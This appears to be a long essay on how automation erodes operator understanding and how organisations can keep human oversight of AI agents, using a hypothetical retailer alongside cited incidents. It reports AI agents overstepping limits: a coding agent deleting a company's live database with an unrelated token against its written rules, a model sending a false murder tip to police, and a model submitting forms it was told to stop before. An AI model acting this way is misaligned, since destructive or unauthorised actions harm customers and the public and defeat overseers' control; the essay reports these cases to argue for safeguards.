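Reporting a doubt has to be easy, because the person who has it often can't say what is wrong. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* describes how nurses used to put coloured paper at the front of a chart or circle a value in red. Electronic records had nothing as visible, and colleagues rarely read the comments that nurses typed into them. The Melbourne hospitals went further by having staff ask every parent the same question repeatedly, so parents did not have to find the courage to interrupt.

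The retailer could put a "something seems off" button beside every case, which clerks could press without explaining why, and ask each clerk at the end of a shift whether anything had surprised them. Someone would sort the reports each day by product, town and carrier, because three clerks who each see one odd claim may not know about the other two. If 15 clerks each made two reports a week and each report took ten minutes to sort and check, the work would take about five hours a week, and most reports would turn up nothing.

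## Does losing operator understanding make an organisation less resilient?

Handling ordinary claims by hand and following up vague doubts would take the retailer's 15 clerks about 30 hours a week between them, and most of the doubts would come to nothing. A manager whose agent rarely makes mistakes could reasonably ask what the shop gets in return. The usual answer is resilience, and the argument for it has four steps:

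1. Some events will go beyond what the designers of the process and its automation prepared for.
2. Handling those events takes somebody who understands the system.
3. Automating routine work removes the practice that maintains this understanding.
4. Nothing else can replace it in time.

If all of this is true, an organisation that automates its routine work becomes less resilient even while its daily results improve. People disagree mostly about whether handling a surprise requires a person who understands the system, and whether something else could do that person's job.

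### Events outside the design

The first step follows from Woods's theory of graceful extensibility, set out in full in 2018. An organisation with finite resources can prepare for only a limited range of events. Because the world keeps changing, some event will eventually fall outside that range.

Such an event, which Woods calls a model surprise, contradicts the organisation's picture of what can happen, much like the fundamental surprises that SNAFUcatchers describe. It need not be large or rare. The burning power banks were a model surprise, but a Christmas with twice the usual returns would not be. The theory doesn't predict how often these surprises happen, and a lucky organisation may go years without a serious one.

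Woods also argues that systems are generally more brittle than the people in charge realise. Staff in many roles see bottlenecks coming and make up for gaps in the system, as the retailer's clerks did when they rang the warehouse before an expensive refund. Managers who never see this work may cut the resources that make it possible. He therefore proposes measuring how much room for manoeuvre an organisation has left, relative to what it will need to handle present and coming events.

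Suppose the retailer's agent improves, so that exceptions fall from 150 a day to 60, and the retailer cuts staff until the team can handle 80 a day instead of 200. The remaining staff are as busy as before, at 75% of capacity, but they can absorb only 20 extra cases a day, where the old team could absorb 50. If a surprise brings 40 extra cases a day, the old team could have handled them all, but the new team's backlog grows by 20 cases every day. Had the retailer kept the whole team, its margin would have grown to 140 cases, so the backlog results from the staff cuts rather than the agent's improvement.

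### Agents as first responders

Spare staff help only if they can work out what to do. In *Dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021), Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, argues that operators facing a completely new failure have to improvise changes to the system. If they choose well, the system works again, even though nobody designed it to handle that failure.

Agents may now be able to do much of that work. Software companies usually have engineers take turns being on call, ready to respond at any hour when something breaks. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that agents should respond first. He points out that because an alert may wake somebody, companies set their alert thresholds high and ignore weak signs of trouble, such as a queue slightly longer than usual for the time of week. An agent can examine thousands of such signs cheaply.

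In his design, the agent closes false alarms and records its reasons. When it finds a real fault, it investigates several explanations in parallel, then repairs the fault automatically or proposes a change to the code with the evidence attached. An engineer accepts or rejects the proposal. The agent calls a person to investigate only when it can't solve the problem itself. It also checks every code change before release for ways the change could cause an outage.

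Tane is building a company around this idea, and he gives no figures for how often agents succeed. He suggests a trial in which a team picks its noisiest alert, has an agent post a diagnosis each time before any engineer looks, and counts how often over two weeks the engineers reach a conclusion the agent missed. This is a sensible way to begin, but the noisiest alert is usually a familiar one, so an agent could miss nothing in the trial without being tested on a new kind of failure.

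Some companies already work partly in this way. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes a message he received at 10 p.m. saying that about 44 tests on a new service were not running. He would once have expected to spend an hour investigating, but he asked Claude, which found that the tests had disappeared that morning when somebody turned on a feature flag, a switch for part of the software. This is a single case, and Anthropic sells Claude, but it shows that an AI agent, and not only a person, can sometimes work out what has gone wrong.

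However, Tane's design still relies on people. He wants the agent to call an engineer for anything "genuinely novel", and that engineer has to understand the system. The engineer who decides whether a proposed repair is safe must understand it too, particularly since people tend to accept what a machine proposes. Under his proposal, an organisation would need these engineers less often, so they would get less practice, as Bainbridge would have expected.

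### Hochstein's forecast

Hochstein (2026) replied to Tane's article a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. He treats an agent on call as a control system. Under Ashby's law, a controller has to be more complex the more system states it must handle, so an agent complex enough to run a company's software is hard for people to predict. He mentions incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents pursued their goals in ways that no reasonable colleague would have chosen.

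Hochstein expects agents to repair many faults. He predicts that they will one day meet a fault they cannot handle and make it worse by trying to repair it. People will join late and have to understand the original fault, the failed repairs and the agents' behaviour all at once. They may even have to fight agents that keep attempting repairs. He does not report an incident in which this has happened.

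The retailer's payment service might become slow to confirm payments. The agent treats the unconfirmed payments as failed and sends them again. By the time it calls an engineer, 300 customers have been paid twice and the log is full of retries. The engineer has to find out why the confirmations were late, which payments went through and what the agent will do next.

Some evidence from aviation suggests that automation can cause this kind of trouble. Woods summarises a study by Rayo and colleagues, which found that automated systems could counteract a crew's attempts to recover. When one system compensated for another's misbehaviour, it could put the aircraft into an unusual state that was even harder to recover from. Handovers to the crew could be late and abrupt. Crews played a central part in resolving these situations by reconfiguring the automation.

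But the researchers chose cases in which something had gone wrong, so their study can't show how often automation prevents trouble. Aircraft automation also differs greatly from an agent built on a language model. The study makes Hochstein's forecast plausible but doesn't show how likely it is. The outcome also depends on the agent's design. The retailer could allow its agent one retry and then make it stop, which would leave the engineer much less to fix.

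Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, makes the related prediction that average repair time will fall but complex incidents will take much longer to fix, because the engineers who respond to them will be out of practice. He works for Rootly, which offers incident simulations, so he too has a commercial interest. But his prediction is easy to test if companies don't look only at the average.

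Suppose a company has 95 routine incidents and 5 difficult ones a month. Agents cut a routine repair from 60 minutes to 10, but a difficult one now takes eight hours instead of four. The average repair time still falls from 69 minutes to about 34, so the company has to report difficult incidents separately to see whether it has become less resilient.

### Why practice disappears

Bainbridge's analysis, the experiments with programmers and the colonoscopy study all suggest that people can lose or fail to acquire skills when automation does the work. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite similar findings about pilots. In a study of 126 airline pilots, recent flying practice was a better predictor than total flight experience of how well they flew a precision approach by hand, although pilots who fly by hand more often may also be those who are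 good at it. Another study found that pilots who rely on automation keep their control-handling skills better than the thinking skills that manual flying requires, which is worrying for anyone whose job is mainly diagnosis.

A company can avoid losing operator understanding by automating the work and paying separately for operators to practise. Gan and Gan, an economist and a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, use a mathematical model to explain why even a well-run company might decide against this.

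In their model, an organisation looks for errors with an automated checker, which sometimes goes out of service, and with trained staff. The ability to tell faulty cases from sound ones has a standard measure, *d*′ ("d-prime"):

*d*′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound cases flagged)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.645. The measure includes false alarms because a reviewer who flagged everything would catch every error. The model treats the sources of evidence as independent, so their contributions add up when squared:

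*d*′² = baseline + human skill + checker

The baseline, 0.25, is what people can detect without special training. When the checker fails, its contribution drops to zero.

The value of skill depends on how much the checker already catches. For staff with a skill of 0.48 who flag 5% of sound cases, one more unit of skill raises detection from 53% to 64% when they work with a weak checker, which contributes 2.25. With a strong checker, which contributes 16, it raises detection from 99.3% to 99.5%. Without any checker it would raise detection from 21% to 37%, but the organisation expects to have no checker only part of the time. Practice costs the same in every case, so the organisation with the better checker pays for less of it.

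Gan and Gan calculated what three organisations would do that differ only in their checkers. In each case, the checker fails after it has worked for a long time:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
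| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a model whose inputs Gan and Gan chose for illustration and did not measure at any organisation. A period in the model has no fixed length. The gap closes fairly quickly because each organisation starts to rebuild its skill as soon as the checker fails. An organisation that took longer to train people would stay exposed for longer.

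The organisation with the strongest checker foresees the loss of skill and bears all the harm from the errors it misses, but it still has the lowest expected cost, 0.701 per period compared with 1.835 for the organisation with the weakest checker. Over a long run that includes interruptions, it misses 8.8% of errors, while the other misses 15.0%. During the interruptions alone, it misses 41.3% and the other misses 23.0%. The same sensible decision can therefore improve average performance and worsen performance during interruptions.

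An organisation can keep a reserve of skill and still benefit from a better checker. If the organisation with the strongest checker had to be able to catch at least half of all errors without it at any time, its cost would rise by 0.106, or about 15%, to 0.807. That is still less than half the cost with the weakest checker. However, an organisation that considers only expected cost will not choose to keep the reserve.

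Organisations that don't bear all the harm have a further reason to neglect practice. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm catches 23% of errors when the checker first fails, while one that bears all of it catches 50%. The retailer may be in this position with hot batteries, since the customer would suffer most of the damage from a fire.

An organisation can recover part of the loss immediately by accepting more false alarms. When the strongest checker fails, the staff who use it catch 21.5% of errors if they flag 5% of sound cases, and 50.6% if they flag 20%. The retailer would then flag about 2,000 sound refunds a week instead of 500. At five minutes each, the extra 1,500 would take 125 hours a week.

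The result depends on human skill and the checker doing partly the same job. A tool that shows patterns only an expert can interpret might make expertise more valuable. In this model, improving the checker always lowers the value of skill if staff flag more than about 2.3% of sound cases. With a stricter limit on false alarms, improving a weak checker can raise the value of skill.

More importantly, the model covers only a kind of error the organisation has specified and a checker failure it has recognised. Gan and Gan state that it does not show that an organisation is protected against unknown failures. The model explains why practice disappears, but it doesn't measure resilience in Woods's sense, which concerns events nobody specified.

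### Retraining, second checkers and safe stops

Organisations often plan to train people if the automation fails. Gan and Gan calculate how much skill people must already have for that plan to succeed. Suppose the work requires a skill of 1, people lose 10% of their skill each period, and training that starts when the automated checker fails takes effect four periods later. The organisation then has to make four decisions before the training helps, one immediately and one in each of the next three periods.

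An organisation that starts with exactly 1 has 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 for the later decisions, so it falls short on all three. To have 1 left at the last of them, it needs a starting stock *S* such that:

*S* × 0.9³ = 1, so *S* = 1/0.729 ≈ 1.37

On the first day, the organisation must have 1.37 times the skill the work requires. If training took eight periods, it would need 1/0.9⁷, or about 2.09 times. It would need less if some trainees were already on their way. For example, a group that adds 0.2 times the required skill in time for the third decision would lower the starting requirement from 1.37 to about 1.12.

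The loss rate here is hypothetical, and skill may fade more slowly if people do the work by hand during the failure. The calculation also assumes that the failure lasts until the training takes effect. It is useful because it requires a manager who relies on retraining to estimate how much skill the work needs, how fast people lose it and how long training takes.

An organisation may need no human reserve if a second checker can do the job, but the two checkers have to fail independently. Suppose each is out of service 2% of the time, or about 175 hours a year. If their failures are unrelated, both are out at the same time for about three and a half hours a year. That rises to almost 90 hours if half of each one's failures come from a cloud provider they share.

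Checkers can also share a mistake while both are running. Gan and Gan give the example of a reviewer and a second AI model that rely on the same incorrect reference material. Two models that read the retailer's product data would both pass the refund for the power bank, because it would appear to be a harmless accessory in an allowed price range. A feed of safety notices would be a better second checker than another copy of the agent, since it contains different information.

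The organisation could also suspend the service. If the retailer stops paying refunds for two days, customers will be annoyed, but staff will have time to find the fault or bring in an expert. Somebody still has to recognise when to stop and judge when it is safe to start again, but they no longer have to do it in minutes.

Other work cannot be paused safely. In Kalache's account of TransAsia Airways Flight 235, an automatic system adjusted one engine's propeller shortly after take-off so that it stopped giving thrust. The plane could have flown on the other engine, but the crew misidentified the problem, and the plane crashed 117 seconds after the first warning. That was too little time to train a replacement or call in an expert.

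Engineers can sometimes design a system to need less from its operators. PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors* describes new US rules that provide for "self-reliant-mitigation" reactors, with options for smaller staffs and remote operation. Such a design can remove the need for quick human action in accidents that its engineers foresaw. This makes the reactor more robust to those accidents, but does not settle who would handle one that the engineers had not foreseen.

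Whether anything can replace operator understanding in time therefore depends on the task. An organisation can find out by asking how long it could stop work, what else would detect an error and how soon qualified help could arrive.

### Keeping people in practice

Practice and simulation are the best-supported ways to maintain understanding, though the evidence comes mainly from aviation and medicine. Tests with planted errors are a sound way to measure what people can still do. Guided tours of a system are promising, but nobody has yet shown that they preserve a team's understanding.

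Regulators of dangerous work already set minimum amounts of practice. Under eCFR's *§ 55.53 Conditions of licenses*, part of the online US code of federal regulations, the operator of a nuclear power reactor must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who works fewer must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before working alone again. Under eCFR's definitions, the operator must hold a position on the shift crew that requires a licence, so an office job at the plant would not count. The US nuclear regulator is revising its rules on operators' licences (NRC, 2026), so these conditions may change.

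Gan and Gan report that airline pilots need at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. The studies of pilots support the idea that recent practice matters, but they don't show that three landings or seven shifts is the right number. A quiet shift also may not test an operator's ability to diagnose a fault.

Encouraging practice is a weaker measure if nobody records it. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, but in 2016 government auditors found that the agency was not well positioned to determine how often pilots did so. If the retailer has each clerk decide 20 claims a week without the copilot, it should record the kinds of claim they decide, because clerks may otherwise choose the easy ones.

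Testing reviewers without the automated checker can show whether the practice is enough. The retailer could take 200 refunds that its staff have verified, plant an error in each of 100, and have reviewers judge all 200. If they catch 50 errors and flag 5 sound refunds, their *d*′ is 1.645. Squaring this gives 2.71, and subtracting the baseline of 0.25 leaves a skill of 2.46. To catch 90% of the errors with the same rate of false alarms, they would need a skill of 8.31, more than three times as much.

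A test of this size can separate those two levels, but it is too imprecise to detect the fading from one period to the next. The retailer would learn more by also testing the checker alone and the reviewers working with it. If the reviewers and checker together do worse than their separate results predict, the reviewers may be deferring to the checker, or both may be relying on the same evidence. If the checker's own score falls on recent cases, it may have gone out of date without anyone noticing.

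Gan and Gan present these tests as a proposal that nobody has yet validated as a whole, although the statistics behind it are standard. Reactor operators already face simulated faults in their training. The main limitation is that the tests cover only the kinds of error somebody thought to plant, so a reviewer who finds every missing approval may still overlook a customer's remark about a hot battery.

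Simulated incidents let people practise a whole response, including the confusion at the start. A review cited by Gan and Gan found that, for specific skills, medical simulation with deliberate practice produced better results than traditional clinical training. Kalache describes a simulator in which engineers handle an outage at an online shop while language models play the chief executive and customer support. He argues that reading an agent's explanation of a repair is no substitute for doing the repair, but gives no results from the simulator.

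Some companies that run large digital services go further and deliberately cause small failures in working systems. Woods explains that they learn from these failures which skills and tools help. The support for this approach comes from case studies. The retailer would also need to be sure that it could contain any failure it caused.

In a system walkthrough, someone explains to colleagues how the system works and why people built it that way. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) describes a web tool for recording these explanations and keeping them current. A developer marks the important points, such as a user's need, a design decision, a piece of code, a test or an unanswered question, and links them on a map. A tour leads through some of these points in order, with comments on how they connect. A tour for the retailer might start with the price of return postage, move to the 30-euro rule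 and the code that applies it, and end with the question of what happens when an item is dangerous.

AI helps maintain the map by comparing it with the code and reporting descriptions that no longer match, or recent decisions that nobody has recorded. By default, people write the explanations themselves. Storey calls this effort "productive friction" and expects it to build understanding that a finished AI summary would not. She and her colleagues tried a similar idea about 20 years ago, but developers found the tours too laborious to maintain.

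Storey used the tool for six months while she built it. After she made more than 20 changes with AI in one evening, the tool reported that one decision contradicted an older record. A new colleague relying on that record would have learned the opposite of what the code did. Recording the new decision was tedious, but it helped her pick up the work again some weeks later. This is one person's experience with her own tool, and Storey states that she has not yet validated the claim that tours reduce cognitive or intent debt. She plans to compare tours made by people with tours made by AI.

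The retailer would need both tours and repair practice. A tour can preserve the reasons behind a system, but an engineer who has read it may still be slow to repair a live fault, and even a lot of repair practice may not teach an employee why a rule exists. It would make sense to start with the parts of the system where a mistake does the most harm.

### When the argument holds

Losing operator understanding makes an organisation less resilient when all of the following are true: an unexpected event can make the automation fail, stopping would do serious harm or come too late, there is no independent substitute for that understanding, and people could not relearn the system in time. The loss does not always reduce resilience, because agents can diagnose some faults that would once have needed an engineer, organisations can pay for practice after they automate, and a second checker or a safe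 stop can sometimes do what people would otherwise have to do.

Most refunds don't meet these conditions. A customer can wait a few days for 48 euros, so the retailer can accept its clerks taking longer over a disputed claim than they used to. But a fault in the link to the payment service could cause thousands of people to be paid twice within minutes. The retailer should have engineers who can diagnose such a fault without the agent, and should occasionally test whether they still can.

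The power bank case is harder to classify, because every substitute for understanding is used only after somebody notices that something is wrong. The retailer could have suspended refunds, switched to another checker or called an expert, but in October it had no obvious reason to, because the agent was running and the refunds followed the policy. To see the problem, someone, or another agent with the right information, had to connect a customer's remark about heat with a rule about postage. An organisation that has lost the people who could make that connection may never use its fallbacks, even if they are excellent.

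## From a warning to an effective response

Even if a clerk at the retailer connects a customer's hot power bank with the rule about postage, the agent will still tell other customers to keep their power banks until somebody changes the policy or stops the messages. The clerk's warning has to reach someone who believes it, can act in time to prevent harm, and has the authority to change how the system runs.

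Any one of these conditions can fail. She may write to a mailbox that nobody reads at weekends. The product safety manager may put her message aside because the last 30 reports of odd products were all harmless. He may believe her only a week later, after the battery has caught fire. Or he may believe her immediately but be unable to edit the policy, because only the head of refunds can, and the head of refunds is on holiday. If each condition holds nine times out of ten, independently of the others, about 66% of correct warnings lead to an effective response (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

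*Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) argues that detecting a problem has limited value when nobody has the authority to pause the system or redirect a case. On whether people raise problems, it cites Edmondson's field study of 51 manufacturing teams, in which teams whose members felt safe to speak up also showed more learning behaviour. This finding is a correlation from factories, and most direct studies of AI at work measure productivity or reliance on advice, so applying it to organisations that use AI agents is still an inference.

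People can also believe a warning too readily. Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which physicians read chest X-rays less accurately when they received wrong advice, whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

### The arithmetic of alerts

How much belief an alert deserves depends on how many alerts of the same kind are real. Imagine a larger company that handles 10,000 refunds a day, of which 10 are bad because they pay the wrong person or the wrong amount. An automatic detector catches 90% of the bad refunds and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones. Every day it produces:

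- 10 × 0.9 = 9 correct alerts
- 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200 false alerts

Only 9 of the 209 alerts, about 4%, are real. At three minutes each, staff need almost ten and a half hours to read them all. The detector is still quite informative, since a refund with an alert is 43 times as likely to be bad as an average refund. But a clerk who spends an hour on 20 alerts has a 41% chance of finding nothing wrong, and she may well conclude that the detector is useless. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector would have to flag only 0.09% of sound refunds.

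The company can rank the alerts so that staff read the most suspicious ones first. In random order, the first 60 alerts would contain two or three real ones. If ranking by the detector's scores puts eight of the nine real alerts in the first 60, staff can find almost as many bad refunds in three hours as they would in ten. The ranking should also reflect the possible harm. An alert with a 2% chance of being a 5,000-euro mistake has an expected loss of 100 euros, so it should come before one with a 50% chance of being a 40-euro mistake, which has an expected loss of 20 euros.

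Staff could instead read a random quarter of the alerts, or 52. They would miss most of the nine bad refunds, so this does little for individual customers. But they would have a 93% chance of seeing at least one, and if all nine have the same cause, such as a faulty update, one may be enough to lead staff to the fault.

A second signal helps most when its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. Suppose the payment service has its own check, which catches 80% of bad refunds and flags 5% of sound ones. If staff read only the refunds that both checks flag, they read about 17 a day, of which seven are bad. If they read every refund that either check flags, they find nearly all the bad ones but need 35 hours of staff time a day.

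| What staff read | Alerts a day | Bad refunds found | Share of alerts that are real | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every alert from the detector | 209 | 9 | 4% | 10.4 hours |
| The 60 highest-ranked alerts | 60 | 8 | 13% | 3 hours |
| A random quarter of the alerts | 52 | 2 | 4% | 2.6 hours |
| Refunds that both checks flag | 17 | 7 | 42% | 52 minutes |
| Refunds that either check flags | 699 | 9.8 | 1.4% | 35 hours |

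The figure of 17 holds only if the two checks produce false alarms independently. If both use the same untidy customer records, the second might repeat half of the detector's false alarms. Staff would then have about 107 alerts to read, and only 7% would be real.

When the errors are wrong amounts of money, the company can probably accept missing three bad refunds a day if that gives its staff a short list they take seriously. It might choose differently for products that can injure people. The time an alert spends in the queue adds to the time needed to detect the problem, which may be several days for a gradual change.

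### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Some harm happens too quickly for anyone to read an alert. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. In a statement reposted by ETC Maryland (2026), its founder, Jer Crane, described how an AI coding agent deleted the company's live database in April 2026. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the test environment when it found that a login credential did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. The volume held the live database and the backups stored with it, and Crane says one command deleted them all in nine seconds.

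Even if an alarm had gone off when the agent sent the command, a person who needed three minutes to read it would have been far too late. Only protections already in place could have stopped the deletion or made it reversible.

The agent had used an access token (a key that lets software act on an account) that it found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete storage. He writes that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab, who works at Railway, writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company did offer tokens restricted to one project or environment, but that its procedure for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. In both accounts, this token could do far more than its purpose required. As in the Kiro disruption at AWS, the software permitted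 an action that the people in charge would have refused.

The agent also had written rules against destructive commands. When Crane asked for an explanation afterwards, it listed the rules it had broken, in what he calls a confession. This is poor evidence of why the agent deleted the volume, because a model's later explanation is not a record of what led to the action. But the explanation does suggest that written rules were not enough to prevent the deletion.

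The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, rental companies had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. He had alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

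Abdelwahab writes that the customer eventually got everything back and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. He adds that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the customer's dashboard. An organisation with backups therefore also needs to know where they are, who can restore them and how long that takes, which it can find out by practising a restore.

Before the incident, a customer who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion by direct command took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to direct commands and to backups. With this delay, Crane could have undone the deletion as soon as he noticed it.

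Railway had probably received an earlier warning. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on its support forum, another customer asks for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the date Crane's statement implies for his own loss. A Railway employee replies that the command deletes permanently and that the 48-hour window covers only the dashboard. The employee therefore knew about the difference, but may have had no authority to change how deletion worked. The reply is dated only "2 months ago", but it describes the old behaviour, so it probably came before the change.

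Even with the delay, the database is unavailable until somebody restores it, and the delay doesn't help if nobody notices the problem within two days or if the agent can shorten it. The retailer could hold refunds above 200 euros for an hour before paying them, which few customers would mind. It cannot take back an email, so any check on a message about a dangerous product has to happen before the agent sends it.

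### A false tip in Philadelphia

At the other extreme, a mistake can sit in the records for weeks. On the evening of 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic reported the case that October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. An automated process had told the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. It filled in the police form posing as someone who recalled seeing a person "matching the description" nearby. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes that the page did not describe a suspect.

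The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the report as saying that the model's instructions barred it from logging in or opening accounts, giving personal data, buying anything and making destructive submissions. They did not forbid it to submit forms in general. The model arguably broke no explicit rule, so a program that compared its actions with the instructions might have found nothing wrong. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone, but an investigator who received the tip could not have known this.

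Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. They found the tip marked as spam in their records, and nobody had forwarded it to investigators. Officials did not explain why it went to spam, so it is unclear whether the same protection would work against a better-written tip. Anthropic says its reported incidents had minimal real-world impact. The police department believes its own safeguards limited the effect but did not make the incident less serious.

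Somebody who saw the submission the next morning could have written to warn the police before anyone acted on it. Anthropic had the transcript, but it evidently had no check that promptly flagged submissions to real websites. Anthropic has since ended the process that produced the tip and added a validation step to future tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). It has also suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable.

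Another case in the same report shows why a safeguard needs to be outside the model. In a separate evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page. A program that blocked submissions would not have depended on the model's guess about how the website worked.

An organisation can compare how long an action takes to do harm with how long people take to notice and respond. At the retailer, a fault in the payment link can cause thousands of people to be paid twice in a few minutes, so payments need a limit that software enforces. A power bank may sit in a drawer for weeks before it catches fire, so the retailer needs somebody whose job is to read safety notices every morning, and a way to contact the customers it has already advised.

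### Automation that hides faults

Automatic safeguards can delay a warning. *How Automation Behaviors Helped and Hindered Abnormal Operations* (Rayo and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 18 aviation incidents and accidents to trace how mismatches developed between what the automation did, what the crew did and the actual situation, and how people resolved them. Some of the automation hid another system's faults and handed over control late.

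Woods also lists their findings about warnings and authority. Too many alerts could hide the cue a crew needed to diagnose a problem. Crews could be unsure which system or person had authority over a function, because the automation had changed its configuration without making the change clear. Hidden connections could make two supposedly separate safeguards fail together. Automation could also misbehave at busy moments in a flight, when the crew had less time to work out what was wrong.

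Rayo and colleagues studied aircraft, but the same masking can occur in a refund process. Suppose the retailer's agent makes up to three attempts at each payment, that a failed attempt never moves any money, and that failures are independent of each other:

| Share of attempts that fail | Payments completed within three attempts | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | 1.11 |
| 30% | 97.3% | 1.39 |
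| 60% | 78.4% | 1.96 |

An alarm set to go off when fewer than 95% of payments succeed doesn't go off until about 37% of attempts fail. By then the service is in poor condition, and the engineer who takes over has missed the whole decline. If the retailer also monitors the average number of attempts per payment and sets an alarm at 1.2, that alarm goes off when about 17% of attempts fail.

The engineer also needs to know what the agent has tried and what it is about to do. Woods proposes diagrams that show what each software agent in a group will do next, so that people can keep pace with events. He has custom examples but says there are no tools yet for large systems. The retailer can begin more simply by making the agent stop all retries and list every payment whose result is unknown when a person takes over.

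### Four modes of oversight

People can take over control from an agent without switching it off. Sharma and Pursiainen developed four modes of human oversight for critical infrastructure such as power grids. The last column applies them to refunds.

| Mode | What people do | Where the researchers would use it | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Nothing routinely, though the system has safety limits and fallbacks | Routine work, or actions within milliseconds | Looking up orders and reading the policy |
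| Human on the loop | Supervise, and interrupt or take over if necessary | Steady operation and predictive maintenance | Sending standard messages |
| Human in the loop | Approve each action before it happens | Decisions with serious consequences, such as restoring a service | Paying a refund |
| Human in command | Set the goals, limits and rules within which the system works | Crises and unexpected events | Deciding what happens to dangerous products |

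A human on the loop can intervene, but the system doesn't wait for that person's decision. They would have had little chance of stopping a deletion that took nine seconds. Drawing on recent ISO standards work, Sharma and Pursiainen conclude that more autonomy is acceptable only where people can monitor and interrupt the system and take control in time.

They expect organisations to combine the modes and switch between them according to risk, the time available, the workload and the consequences of an error. They do not specify when to switch or who decides, and they have not tested the scheme. For its refunds, the retailer could adopt this rule:

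1. Any clerk may move a product, or the whole agent, to a stricter mode immediately and without permission.
2. The software does the same for a product that passes 20 refunds in a day or appears in a safety notice. It does so for all payments if they need more than 1.2 attempts on average.
3. Until a person on duty responds, the agent accepts the affected requests but sends no money and no advice about keeping the item.
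4. Only the head of refunds or a named deputy may return to the looser mode. They must first have a written explanation of the cause, settle the unfinished cases and see 50 refunds go through correctly with a person checking each one.

The mode is deliberately easier to tighten than to loosen, because a clerk who tightens it without good reason delays some refunds by a few hours, while a manager who loosens it too early may put more batteries in people's homes. Fifty correct refunds are only modest evidence that the problem is over, since an agent that still mishandled 6% of cases would have almost a 5% chance of getting all 50 right. The deputy should therefore keep checking a sample for some time afterwards. The retailer should also count how often the rule takes effect. If it takes effect for every popular product after Christmas, staff will learn to loosen the mode without checking first.

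A stricter mode also needs enough staff to run it. About 400 power bank owners write in every day, and the staff have room for only 50 more exceptions, so requiring them to approve each case separately would mostly create a queue.

The product safety manager can use her time better by making one rule for everyone. Every owner gets a refund and a message to stop using the power bank, and a carrier approved for damaged batteries collects it. The agent can then apply the rule 400 times, while clerks handle customers who report smoke or an injury. In Sharma and Pursiainen's terms, she is in command, and the agent still does most of the work.

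### Resuming work after an outage

Restarting a system can also do harm, because some work may be half finished. Organisations around the world faced this problem after Microsoft 365, Microsoft's email and office software, went down on 12 November 2026 for nearly 24 hours. Microsoft described the cause as "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI", according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026).

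When Microsoft's servers came back after the outage, waiting traffic overwhelmed them and they stopped responding again, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. Engineers had to repair and restart the servers in groups and restore the traffic gradually. An organisation's agents could create a similar rush if they all began clearing their backlogs at the same time.

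A Microsoft customer also can't tell from a working connection which of its own tasks are complete. *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, describes how the city council in Hamilton, New Zealand, kept its online counters closed over the weekend after Microsoft began restoring services. The council checked the counters and reopened them one at a time. People could still pay bills in person.

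The article then describes a hypothetical hospital whose purchasing agent orders supplies just before the connection fails. The supplier accepts the order, but the confirmation never arrives, so the agent's records still show the order as waiting. If the agent tries again, the hospital may get two deliveries. If the hospital stops all orders, it may run out of something it needs. The hospital first has to compare its records with the supplier's.

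The retailer would have the same problem if it lost contact with its payment service while 300 refunds were under way. Suppose the payment service's records later show that 260 of them went through, 30 never arrived and 10 are unclear. At an average of 28 euros, an agent that repeated all 300 would pay out at least 7,280 euros twice. An agent that cancelled all 300 would leave at least 30 customers without their money. The retailer can avoid both errors by proceeding in this order:

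1. Leave the agent's permission to pay switched off, but let it read records and prepare a list.
2. Match every unfinished refund with the payment service's records, using the number of the request.
3. Check whether the approval is still valid and whether a clerk has already settled the case by phone.
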